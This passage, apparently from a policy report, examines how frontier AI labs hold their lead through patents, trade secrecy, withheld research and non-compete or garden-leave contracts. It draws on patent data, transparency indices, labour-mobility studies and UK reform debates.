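| Microsoft | Not in the top 20 | 585 |
| Samsung | Not in the top 20 | 682 |

Both columns are approximate. Stanford HAI has since raised its total for the United States from 50 models to 59, and for China from 30 to 35. Most applications filed in 2025 were still secret when IFI CLAIMS published its figures in July 2026, so it presumably counted those that patent offices published in 2025. Only Google ranks high on both measures, and small corrections would not change that. Even with ten times as many applications, OpenAI would have fewer than half as many as Google.

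The mismatch between patents and capability is just as large between countries. China receives about three-quarters of the world's AI patents, yet the strongest models are American. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% on the measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), although Anthropic had only about 17 patent families, most of them acquired from others.

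Chinese patents do not restrict a developer that trains its models in California. Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese owners file few of their patents overseas and that Chinese universities rarely commercialise their patents.

Counting a company's patents is the wrong way to test whether they give it control, since one patent on an unavoidable method is worth more than thousands of trivial ones. This is why Google's Transformer patents matter more than its 671 applications. A company's rank in a patent league table is therefore no evidence that it controls anything. Weighting patents by citations helps with the comparison between countries, because the United States leads in both citations and models. It helps much less with companies, since Anthropic has hardly any patents of its own to weight.

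The leading developers also haven't used their patents much against each other. Lumenci found no litigation over OpenAI's patents. MLex's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* reports that Anthropic has joined Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech in a commons for foundational AI patents, meant to reduce legal disputes. The University of Tennessee's research foundation filed the first known patent suit against Anthropic in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. The foundation does not sell a rival model, so it probably wants payment.

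### What patent records can show

Patent data are better evidence of where companies are putting their research effort. They show the move from adversarial networks to language models, for example, and a 40% rise in 2025 in US applications on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Nvidia filed the most applications on agents, followed by Microsoft and Google. This evidence comes late because applications usually aren't published for eighteen months.

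Patent citations can show which earlier inventions people are building on, as in Fang and colleagues' study. However, patent examiners add many of them, and an inventor may never have read the cited patent. Citations also take years to appear, while open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months. According to Stanford HAI, most AI patents receive their first citation after two or three years, and 44% of Chinese ones had received none within ten years, compared with 19% of American ones.

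Patents also miss innovation that companies keep secret or choose not to protect, as *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) points out. Among the Italian firms it studied, more registered trademarks for AI products than filed AI patents, and the two groups were mostly different companies.

Patent counts can also leave out important published work. OpenAI published its early research on training models with human feedback without patenting it, so other companies could use the method freely and OpenAI's patent count did not rise. Developers now publish less of this kind of work. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, and patent records supply little of the missing information.

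## Trade secrecy: why leading labs choose it and whether it preserves their lead

Much of this missing information would have been public ten years ago. In the 2010s, technology companies hired leading machine-learning researchers from universities and promised that they could go on publishing. Because Google published the Transformer, OpenAI could build its GPT models on it. Companies that published nothing had trouble hiring. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, describe how Apple's secrecy protected its hardware designs but put off researchers who wanted to present their work. In 2017 Apple started a machine-learning journal and let its staff speak at the main conferences.

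### How the leading labs stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 said the model had 175 billion weights and listed the training datasets with the share of each. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 contained test results but left out the model's size, architecture, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Google became more secretive at about the same time. According to The Washington Post, its research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that papers would have to wait until Google had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically valuable papers on generative AI for six months.

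Albergotti's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024) links the change to the release of ChatGPT, which set off a race to turn research into products. Companies still published many papers, but fewer that explained how their best models worked. Anthropic said it published all its safety research and held back its capabilities findings for competitive reasons. OpenAI gave both safety and competition as motives, which outsiders cannot easily separate because withholding a dangerous method also keeps it from competitors.

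Developers have since disclosed less about their models. In 2020, Stanford HAI found about as many notable models with open training code as without it, but in 2025 only four of 95 had it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. The largest published weight counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the companies with the biggest models stopped reporting them.

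A second measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose their main data sources and the computing power used in the final training run. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

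Part of that fall comes from a change in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer.

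The most transparent companies on the index do not make frontier models. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs came next. All three sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask where a model's data came from. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although all three had released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed.

The index also counts matters such as water use and government contracts, so a developer can explain its training method in detail and still score badly, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's technical reports describe its models' architecture, the stages of training and the formulas for rewarding good answers, and other developers have adopted several of these methods. DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

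Publishing still has commercial advantages. It attracts researchers and builds a reputation, and a company that rents out computing power may give away software hoping customers will run it on its servers. Publishing a method also makes it harder for others to patent it later. Followers have less of a lead to protect, which may be why the most detailed papers on large models now tend to come from them. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, several other Chinese companies released the weights of their own models. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for changing its policy.

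### Choosing between a patent and a secret

In 2020, large developers were collecting patents while openly sharing much of their research. Calvin and Leung described one possible future that combined patent lawsuits with secrecy. Leading developers have since become more secretive, but they have rarely sued each other over patents.

The economist David Teece offered an explanation of such choices in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), which examines why inventors often earn less than their imitators. He argued that the outcome depends on how hard the invention is to imitate and who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else is needed to make money from it, such as factories, a sales force or customer service. Ease of imitation depends in turn on legal protection and on whether the knowledge can easily be written down. For example, the British company EMI introduced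 the CT scanner in the early 1970s, but General Electric and others with stronger sales and service soon took the market.

In AI, the main complementary assets are computing power, customers and the data that customers generate. Patents on training methods give weak protection, so Teece's theory implies that a leading lab should keep its methods secret and build up these assets. It also implies that a company rich in complementary assets can publish its methods and still profit from them. Google seems to have assumed this until OpenAI, a much smaller company, used Google's published architecture to build a popular product, ChatGPT, before Google did.

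American manufacturers rated secrecy above patents for protecting production processes long before language models existed. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Richard Levin and co-authors asked 650 research managers to rate ways of protecting an innovation on a scale of 1 to 7. Secrecy averaged 4.31 for new processes and patents 3.52, while for new products patents averaged 4.33 and secrecy 3.57. Being first scored higher than both for processes and products. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 industrial laboratories in 1994. Respondents considered secrecy effective for 51% of their process innovations and patents for 23%.

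These surveys are old and cover no AI companies, but the reason for the difference between products and processes also applies to AI. A customer can take a product apart but cannot see how the factory made it. A training recipe is a process, and a company that sells access to its model through an API does not hand over the product either.

Suppose a lab discovers a better way to train models and must choose between patenting it and keeping it secret. The method is worth $20 million a month until rivals have it. A patent would bring in $300 million in royalties, but only if the lab could detect rivals using the method and a court upheld the patent. If the chance of both is 10%, the patent is worth $30 million on average.

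The patent office will not publish the application for 18 months, so filing costs the lab nothing if the secret would have leaked by then anyway. If the secret would last longer, filing costs $20 million for each extra month. The lab breaks even when those losses equal the $30 million from the patent. If v is the monthly value of the secret, R the royalties and p the chance of collecting them, the break-even life of the secret in months is

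T = 18 + (p × R) / v = 18 + 30/20 = 19.5

If the secret would last less than 19.5 months the lab should file, and if it would last longer the lab should keep quiet. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Break-even life of the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 months |
| Secret worth $5 million a month | 24 months |
| Secret worth $100 million a month | 18.3 months |
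| 1% chance of collecting royalties | 18.2 months |
| 50% chance of collecting royalties | 25.5 months |
| Royalties of $3 billion | 33 months |
| Application stays unpublished for 29 months | 30.5 months |

The last row is for a US applicant who opts out of publication before grant. It is based on the 29 months Google waited for its first Transformer patent.

The calculation assumes that the lab knows how long its secret will last. If secrets instead leak at a constant rate and last 12 months on average, the lab should keep quiet, even though that average is below 19.5 months. About 22% of such secrets survive past 18 months, and those last another 12 months on average, so the expected cost of filing is 0.22 × 12 × $20 million, or about $54 million. Under this assumption, filing pays only if the average secret lasts less than about ten months.

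A lab can file a patent application and withdraw it shortly before publication if the secret has not leaked. Filing is therefore an inexpensive way to protect against a leak, and some labs may already be doing this, since outsiders never see withdrawn applications. A lab cannot safely wait for a leak before filing. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit confirmed that a company loses its right to patent a secret process if it sold products made by that process more than a year before filing. The case concerned an artificial sweetener, and courts have yet to decide whether the same rule applies to selling a model's answers.

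A lab that keeps a method secret also risks a rival inventing the same method and patenting it. US law gives the lab a defence if it had been using the method commercially for at least a year before the rival filed.

The example probably overvalues the patent. If most training secrets last only a few months, it implies that labs should patent far more of their methods than they appear to. Patents often take more than two years to obtain, and by then the method may be obsolete. Infringement is also so hard to detect that a lab might have only a 1% chance of collecting royalties. With that chance, a patent with $30 million in potential royalties is worth $300,000, which may not justify taking engineers' time and explaining the method to competitors.

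### How much a hidden method is worth

Secrecy concentrates frontier capability only if hidden methods make a large difference to what a model can do, they stay hidden long enough to matter, and rivals cannot work them out for themselves.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. A follower who learned every new method a year late would therefore need about three times as much computing power as the leader to match it. With a four-month delay, roughly the lag of open-weight models behind the leaders, the follower would need about 1.4 times as much. The estimate concerns the first stage of training, and later stages may be improving at a different rate.

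Stanford HAI gives a more striking example. It reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and it credits careful selection of the training data alone. "Comparable" is generous, since Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics test while the other models in Stanford HAI's chart scored above 91%. Olmo's developers also used some distillation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Better data can help a lot, but this example does not show exactly how much.

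Computing power may matter more than methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If better methods make computing power three times as effective each year, having a tenth as much is equivalent to missing about two years of those improvements. No lab appears to have kept an important method to itself for nearly that long, although outsiders would not necessarily know.

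### How long methods stay hidden

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies and reported in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year.

AI has at least as many routes for leaks. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other labs. Customers see the model's answers, and rivals can train on them. Companies publish hints in technical reports and product announcements. Sometimes a rival learns only that a result is possible, but even this helps it decide which research to fund.

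In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose when the model had more time to think, but it hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and an account of its training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

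DeepSeek may have used ideas from former OpenAI staff or answers from OpenAI's models, so the episode does not prove that it found the method independently. Still, OpenAI's secrecy over a major advance protected its lead for only a few months. Once DeepSeek published its method, everyone else could use it, including developers that had made no progress on their own.

A few well-known cases cannot show how long methods usually stay secret, because they include only the secrets that got out. A method that one lab has used quietly for three years would not appear in any study. The short capability lag is better evidence because it reflects the combined effect of all methods, known and unknown. It suggests that followers either learn the important methods or find good substitutes.

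### The cost of rediscovery

In a 1980s survey by Levin and his colleagues, managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's new process, ahead of hiring its staff or reading its patents. Rediscovering a rival's method may be harder in AI if each experiment needs a great deal of computing power. To test this, Barnett listed 36 published innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate the computing power behind each one.

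About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than one server of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that were standard for training in 2023 and 2024. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, and Grok 4's training took more than 12 million times as many. Some innovations needed many chips for only a short time. ZeRO, a way of splitting a large model across chips, involved very little calculation but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, because its inventors had to test it at scale.

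Among innovations that needed a lot of computation, the total computation rose about 2.5 times a year, while the hardware needed for innovations in general roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 GPUs, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most university groups could not.

Barnett's figures probably understate the resources needed to rediscover a secret. They leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method still works in a much larger model. They also leave out the secret methods of closed labs, which are the ones a rival would have to rediscover. Developers of open models can use only published ideas and their own, so a list compiled from those models will favour innovations that others found easy to reproduce.

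Failed experiments may account for most of the cost of developing a model. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, not the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu do too, even though they could copy many ideas from the leaders. A rival that knows a method works still doesn't know which of fifty variations failed, or which one works only in a small model.

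Some rediscoveries have nonetheless been fast and cheap. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes in late 2020, and a small team of academics came close to matching it within seven months, using the limited information that was public. The academics had a precise target and a public test of success. Developers of reasoning models also had clear targets, such as mathematics problems with known answers, but an engineer trying to improve a general-purpose assistant has a much vaguer one.

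Epoch AI argues that copying cannot close a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a follower who learned a method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader continued to improve. Leading labs also learn from their followers by reading their papers and inspecting their open models. The best argument that secrecy favours the leaders is that a closed lab can adopt everything DeepSeek publishes while publishing nothing in return.

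### What the leader gains by seeing its own best model

Secrecy may also help a leader beyond protecting any single method. The company that built the best model can improve it directly, while its competitors must start from weaker models. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea and tests it on competitions.

In this model, a solution has many parts, each with its own quality score. An innovator either starts from scratch or tries to improve one part of the best known solution. Starting from scratch occasionally produces a large advance and is open to anyone, but most records come from improving one part at a time, which requires access to the best solution.

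If solutions are secret, the model implies that the current record holder's chance of setting a new record on the nth attempt falls in proportion to 1/ln n, while an outsider's falls in proportion to 1/n. Ignoring constants, the holder's chance is about 22 times the outsider's at the hundredth attempt (0.22 against 0.01) and about 145 times at the thousandth. A small initial lead would therefore become harder to overcome with each attempt.

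Yin and Wang compared this with data from 19 programming contests on very hard optimisation problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see and copy each entry immediately, while in later ones the organisers hid all entries for the first two days. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed periods of the same length. In a separate set of data-science contests with secret entries, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while other contestants' rate fell roughly as the model predicted.

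The contest results give qualified support to the claim that openness speeds up progress. They count records but not how much each one improved on the last, and an open contest might produce many tiny improvements. Copying a contest entry and changing a line takes almost no effort, whereas improving a frontier model can take weeks of experiments on expensive chips. The gap between record holders and outsiders may also reflect skill, because the best contestants are more likely to hold the record.

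Yin and Wang found the same general pattern of long pauses and bursts of records in 10,439 AI algorithms, but they tested secrecy only in contests. Outsiders in those contests could not see the best entry at all, whereas AI companies sell access to their best models, so rivals can study how those models behave. Open-weight models also give outsiders a starting point only a few months behind the frontier. As long as somebody keeps releasing strong weights, outsiders' disadvantage is probably much smaller than Yin and Wang's model implies.

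Keeping a model secret can preserve a company's lead, but it can also slow progress for everyone, including the company, which loses the improvements outsiders would have made. IBM came up with the idea for RISC, a simplified type of processor, in 1975 but set it aside because it had no commercial use for it. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and spent years developing it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now has a RISC-based processor, as Albergotti recounts.

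### If every method became public

If every lab published its full training recipe tomorrow, the companies with the most computing power would still train the largest models. How much this would matter depends partly on how one measures capability, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and methods.

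The gap between leading labs and their competitors eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, because both approach the limit. It can last forever on a measure such as the length of task a model can complete, which has no limit.

How much a lead in performance matters depends on the customer. Under a common rule for how models improve with scale, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power, so a company with ten times its rival's computing power would make about 30% fewer errors. If the rival fails on 10% of tasks, the leader fails on 7%, a gap of three percentage points. After both cut their error rates tenfold, they fail on 1% and 0.7%, a gap of 0.3 points. A customer who only needs a model that is usually right would barely notice that gap, but one for whom each error is very expensive would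 still have 30% fewer of them with the leader's model.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that the poorer follower gets every improvement in method at the same time as the richer leader. Secrecy breaks that assumption. If it only delays the follower by a fixed time, the effect is the same as giving the leader somewhat more computing power. If some methods never spread, the leader's advantage grows each year. The follower would still catch up eventually on a measure with an upper limit, because cheaper chips alone would move it towards that limit, but secrecy could widen a permanent gap on a measure without one. Followers have stayed within a few months of the leaders so far, which fits a delay better than methods that never spread.

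Leading labs could extend their lead by using their strongest unreleased models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from this modest but thought they would probably grow within a few years. If they do, the gap in capability could widen even if the difference in computing power stays the same, because followers would have to discover the leaders' methods without the models used to find them.

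Trade secret law provides only part of the advantage of secrecy. A lab could keep its recipe on guarded servers without the law's help, and the law does not stop a rival from rediscovering the recipe. The law matters most for knowledge that is expensive to recreate and easy to carry away. For example, a departing engineer can remember which of a lab's expensive experiments failed without copying any files. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for trade secret law in most US states, says that protection extends to the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

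## Non-compete clauses, garden leave and the movement of researchers

An employer can seldom prove what a departing engineer remembers, or that the engineer used it in the next job. Many employers therefore try to stop departing staff from working for rivals for a while. Their ability to do so depends heavily on where the staff work.

Some of the knowledge a researcher takes to a new job is specific, such as the mix of data in the last training run. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, use "tacit knowledge" for things like unfinished research, methods and failed experiments, which inventors produce alongside their patents. Other knowledge is more general. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running very large experiments, and the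 ability to recruit other scientists.

Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements cover only knowledge specific to an employer. An engineer who joins a rival may use general skill in diagnosing a failed training run, but may not hand over the old employer's unpublished data mix. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate because the engineer uses both at once.

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time, whatever the employee knows, so the employer does not have to separate its trade secrets from the employee's general skills. Garden leave has much the same effect, but an employee who resigns stays on the payroll for a period and may not work for anyone else until it ends.

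### Where employers can enforce a non-compete

California has refused to enforce non-competes against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions, such as when someone sells a business. Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the rule. One makes a non-compete void regardless of where and when the employee signed it, and lets employees sue an employer who tries to enforce it. The other makes it unlawful to include a non-compete in a contract, and required employers to tell affected staff by 14 February 2024 that their existing clauses were void. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and immediately join the other.

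North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota also ban non-competes. Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, bans them only for workers who earn less than a threshold, which was about $123,000 in 2025, according to *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Leading AI researchers earn far more than that. Since 2025, Florida has let employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes for up to four years.

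The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, tried to ban non-competes nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and opened a public inquiry into non-competes instead. The rule would have allowed garden leave, because the FTC did not count an agreement as a non-compete if the worker stayed employed on full pay.

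British courts will not enforce a non-compete unless the employer shows that it is reasonable, and they accept terms longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases. Few employees challenge one in court, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Department thinks that many people comply with clauses a judge would probably strike out. It estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months.

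China's Labour Contract Law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, but the employer must pay compensation every month. If the contract sets no amount, the courts' default is 30% of the employee's former average pay. DeepSeek could therefore lawfully keep a researcher away from Moonshot for longer than a British court would normally allow. It would gain less from this than a secretive lab would, because its technical reports already explain much of what its researchers know.

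### Twelve months at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London, where it can use restrictions that would be void in California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the lab was barring some staff from joining rivals for six months, and some senior researchers for a year on paid garden leave. People working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, were especially affected, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, had already publicly criticised the contracts. Another former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for that long.

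Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used the restrictions selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

A simple calculation gives some idea of what a year's wait does to the value of a researcher's knowledge. Suppose a researcher leaves the leading lab knowing everything it knows, and joins a company that is L months behind. The company goes on learning by other routes while it waits. If the researcher cannot start for G months, the head start that the company gets from the hire is

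remaining head start = L − G months, or zero if G is larger than L

| New employer's lag | Starts at once | Waits 3 months | Waits 6 months | Waits 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| 18 months | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The best open-weight models lag the leading models by about four months on average. By this estimate, a developer that close behind would learn nothing specific from a DeepMind researcher after a six-month wait, because it would already have caught up with everything the researcher knew on leaving. A company 18 months behind would still benefit after a full year's wait. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, that company would start out needing 5.2 times as much computing power as the leader to match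 it. A researcher who could start immediately might eliminate that whole gap. After a year's wait, the researcher's knowledge would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.7.

The calculation is crude. No single researcher knows everything a lab knows, and an average lag doesn't reflect the occasional method that stays secret for years and would be worth almost as much after garden leave as before. The lag was also measured while many researchers could change jobs freely. If every lab could impose a year's wait, followers would probably fall further behind, and a departing researcher's knowledge would stay valuable for longer.

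General skill goes out of date much more slowly than knowledge of a company's current methods. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character.AI, and Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal costing more than $2 billion. Google already had up-to-date knowledge of its own methods, so that can't have been what it was paying for. When someone like Shazeer spends a year on garden leave, the new employer loses a year of the person's work but still gets the skill afterward.

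Garden leave also favours wealthy employers. If a lab pays 50 researchers $2 million each to stay at home for a year, it spends $100 million and gets no research in return. Google can afford this, but a start-up trying to protect its discoveries from Google usually can't.

### The British government's options

The Department's working paper, published in November 2025, invited comments on several ways of restricting non-competes. Their effects on a highly paid AI researcher at a large London lab would differ a good deal:

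| Option | When the researcher could join a rival |
|---|---|
| Cap every non-compete at a fixed length, such as three months | After three months |
| Set the cap by company size, such as three months for large employers and six for small ones | After three months, or six on leaving a start-up |
| Ban non-competes outright | At once |
| Ban them below a salary threshold | No change, if the researcher earns more than the threshold |
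| Ban them below a threshold and cap them at three months above it | After three months |

The previous government promised the three-month cap in May 2023 but never legislated for it. The Department accepted that a salary threshold meant mainly to protect low-paid workers could lose some of the benefits for competition and innovation, because it would not cover better-paid, more skilled staff. It had also heard that non-competes were holding back competition in technology and AI.

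None of the options would by itself shorten garden leave, although the Department asked whether it should restrict other clauses too. It saw a switch from non-competes to garden leave as a possible benefit of a ban, because workers would at least be paid. But a start-up would wait six months for an engineer under either arrangement, and the engineer's knowledge would be just as old on arrival.

In February 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, supported banning non-competes below a pay threshold and limiting their length above it. In its response to the government's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, the CMA reasoned that well-paid staff could bargain better and could more easily afford a few months without work. The evidence for bargaining is thin, since in a 2022 survey 90% of employees who knew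 about their non-compete before signing had not tried to negotiate it. The CMA also listed paid notice periods and garden leave among the better-targeted alternatives to non-competes. In a 2021 survey, 62% of the businesses that used non-competes already used garden leave, other restrictive clauses or both.

TheCityUK, a financial industry lobby group, argued in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) that the proposed reforms could undermine the dynamism and innovation they were meant to promote.

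AI founders wanted the government to go further. In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, including the heads of ElevenLabs and Synthesia, signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. According to *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026), they warned that companies would find other ways to hold on to staff if ministers dealt only with non-competes. They called labour mobility a "classic collective action problem". Each company might be better off if all companies dropped their restrictions, but a company that does so alone loses staff to rivals and finds it no easier to hire theirs.

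On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes but gave no detail of its contents, as McCafferty (2026) noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote on X that the government would also look at long notice periods. Financial and consulting lobby groups asked for reform instead of abolition, according to Ingham (2026) in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expected firms to make more use of garden leave. The Budget that followed gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

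For frontier AI, how the law treats notice periods and garden leave probably matters more than whether it caps or bans non-compete clauses. Even without a non-compete clause, DeepMind could put a senior researcher on garden leave for a year if the contract allowed it and a court thought the period reasonable.

### What happened when US states changed their laws

Supporters of free movement often point to Silicon Valley. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston, because Californian engineers could take their ideas from company to company while Massachusetts enforced non-competes.

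Two other law professors, Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, disputed this in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020). The regions differed in other ways, and the Massachusetts computer makers had troubles unrelated to employment contracts. Californian employers also had substitutes for non-competes, such as trade secret suits and shares that employees forfeit by leaving early. Barnett and Sichelman thought that the statistical studies of the time measured the law too crudely and relied on too few changes in it. Their main argument for non-competes is that a company will spend less on research and training if its staff can immediately take the results to a competitor.

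Comparing what happened after a state changed its law with what happened in states that kept theirs is more informative than comparing two regions, which cannot settle this question.

In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in each US state and year from 1991 to 2014. Most of the changes in enforceability came from court rulings, which judges are unlikely to have timed to suit the local economy. For each state that changed its law, they compared patenting before and after the change with patenting in states that had not changed theirs, weighting each patent by its later citations.

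An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement of non-compete clauses cut a state's citation-weighted patents by 16–18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. A 10% rise in the tax cost of research is estimated to reduce patenting by about as much.

Johnson and colleagues checked whether the fall merely meant that companies patented less of what they invented, perhaps because non-competes made it safer to keep ideas secret. They found that patenting also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because rivals can copy a product by analysing it. They also detected no change in how often companies reported having valuable trade secrets.

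Reinmuth and Rockall reached a similar result using a separate dataset of legal changes. In March 2004, Ohio's supreme court suddenly made non-competes easier to enforce. Patenting in the state fell well below that of a "synthetic" Ohio, a weighted mix of other states, and inventors there changed employers less often. Across all 26 legal changes in their main sample, between 1991 and 2016, they estimated that an average rise in enforceability reduced patents by 13% and inventors' moves between employers by 22%.

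Hawaii is a closer case to AI because in 2015 it banned non-competes for technology workers only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the ban raised job mobility by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is small, however, and the study did not measure whether the workers who moved took useful ideas with them.

Johnson and colleagues found some evidence that non-competes reduce innovation partly by slowing the flow of ideas between companies. Stricter enforcement reduced patents that cited another American company's work by twice as much as patents that did not. Discouraged effort and people stuck in the wrong jobs would not, on their own, obviously explain why inventions that build on other companies' ideas suffered most. Patenting also fell most in the kinds of technology where inventors' mobility fell most.

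These results partly support Barnett and Sichelman's argument about investment. Johnson and colleagues found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, listed companies invested more in research and other intangible assets but produced fewer patents. This suggests that non-competes encourage research spending but reduce its output. The newer studies also use many more legal changes and a more detailed measure of the law, which answers much of the complaint about method.

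The two studies differ on start-ups. Johnson and colleagues found fewer new businesses after stricter enforcement and an especially large fall in start-ups' patents. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant effect on new firms, and concluded that the loss came mainly from established companies. Reinmuth and Rockall counted applications to start a business, while Johnson and colleagues counted new businesses, which may explain some of the difference. This matters for AI because researchers founding new companies is one of the main ways the number of frontier developers could grow.

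The percentages can't be applied directly to frontier labs, because the studies cover ordinary companies in the years before large language models and count patents, which leading AI labs seldom take out on their training methods. The studies also measure how much innovation there is, not how evenly it is spread among companies. The finding that carries over best is that companies learn less from one another when inventors stay with their employers.

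The investment argument could still be stronger for frontier AI than for the average company, since a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But two of the three developers with the strongest models are Californian companies that could never bind their staff with non-competes, and investors have given them tens of billions of dollars anyway. They have the substitutes that Barnett and Sichelman described, including shares that vest over several years, and a departing researcher cannot take the chips. Since so much frontier AI investment has gone to San Francisco, a lack of non-competes is probably not a serious deterrent.

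### Where researchers go when they can move

Anthropic is the best example of free movement creating a frontier developer. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and OpenAI could not make them wait before competing. In the summer of 2026, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years, along with three other senior researchers, to start Discovery Loop.

However, most researchers who leave a leading lab do not start a company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so three rich companies hired 60% of the leavers. The other 40% includes people who joined or founded start-ups and anyone who went to Microsoft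 or another large company.

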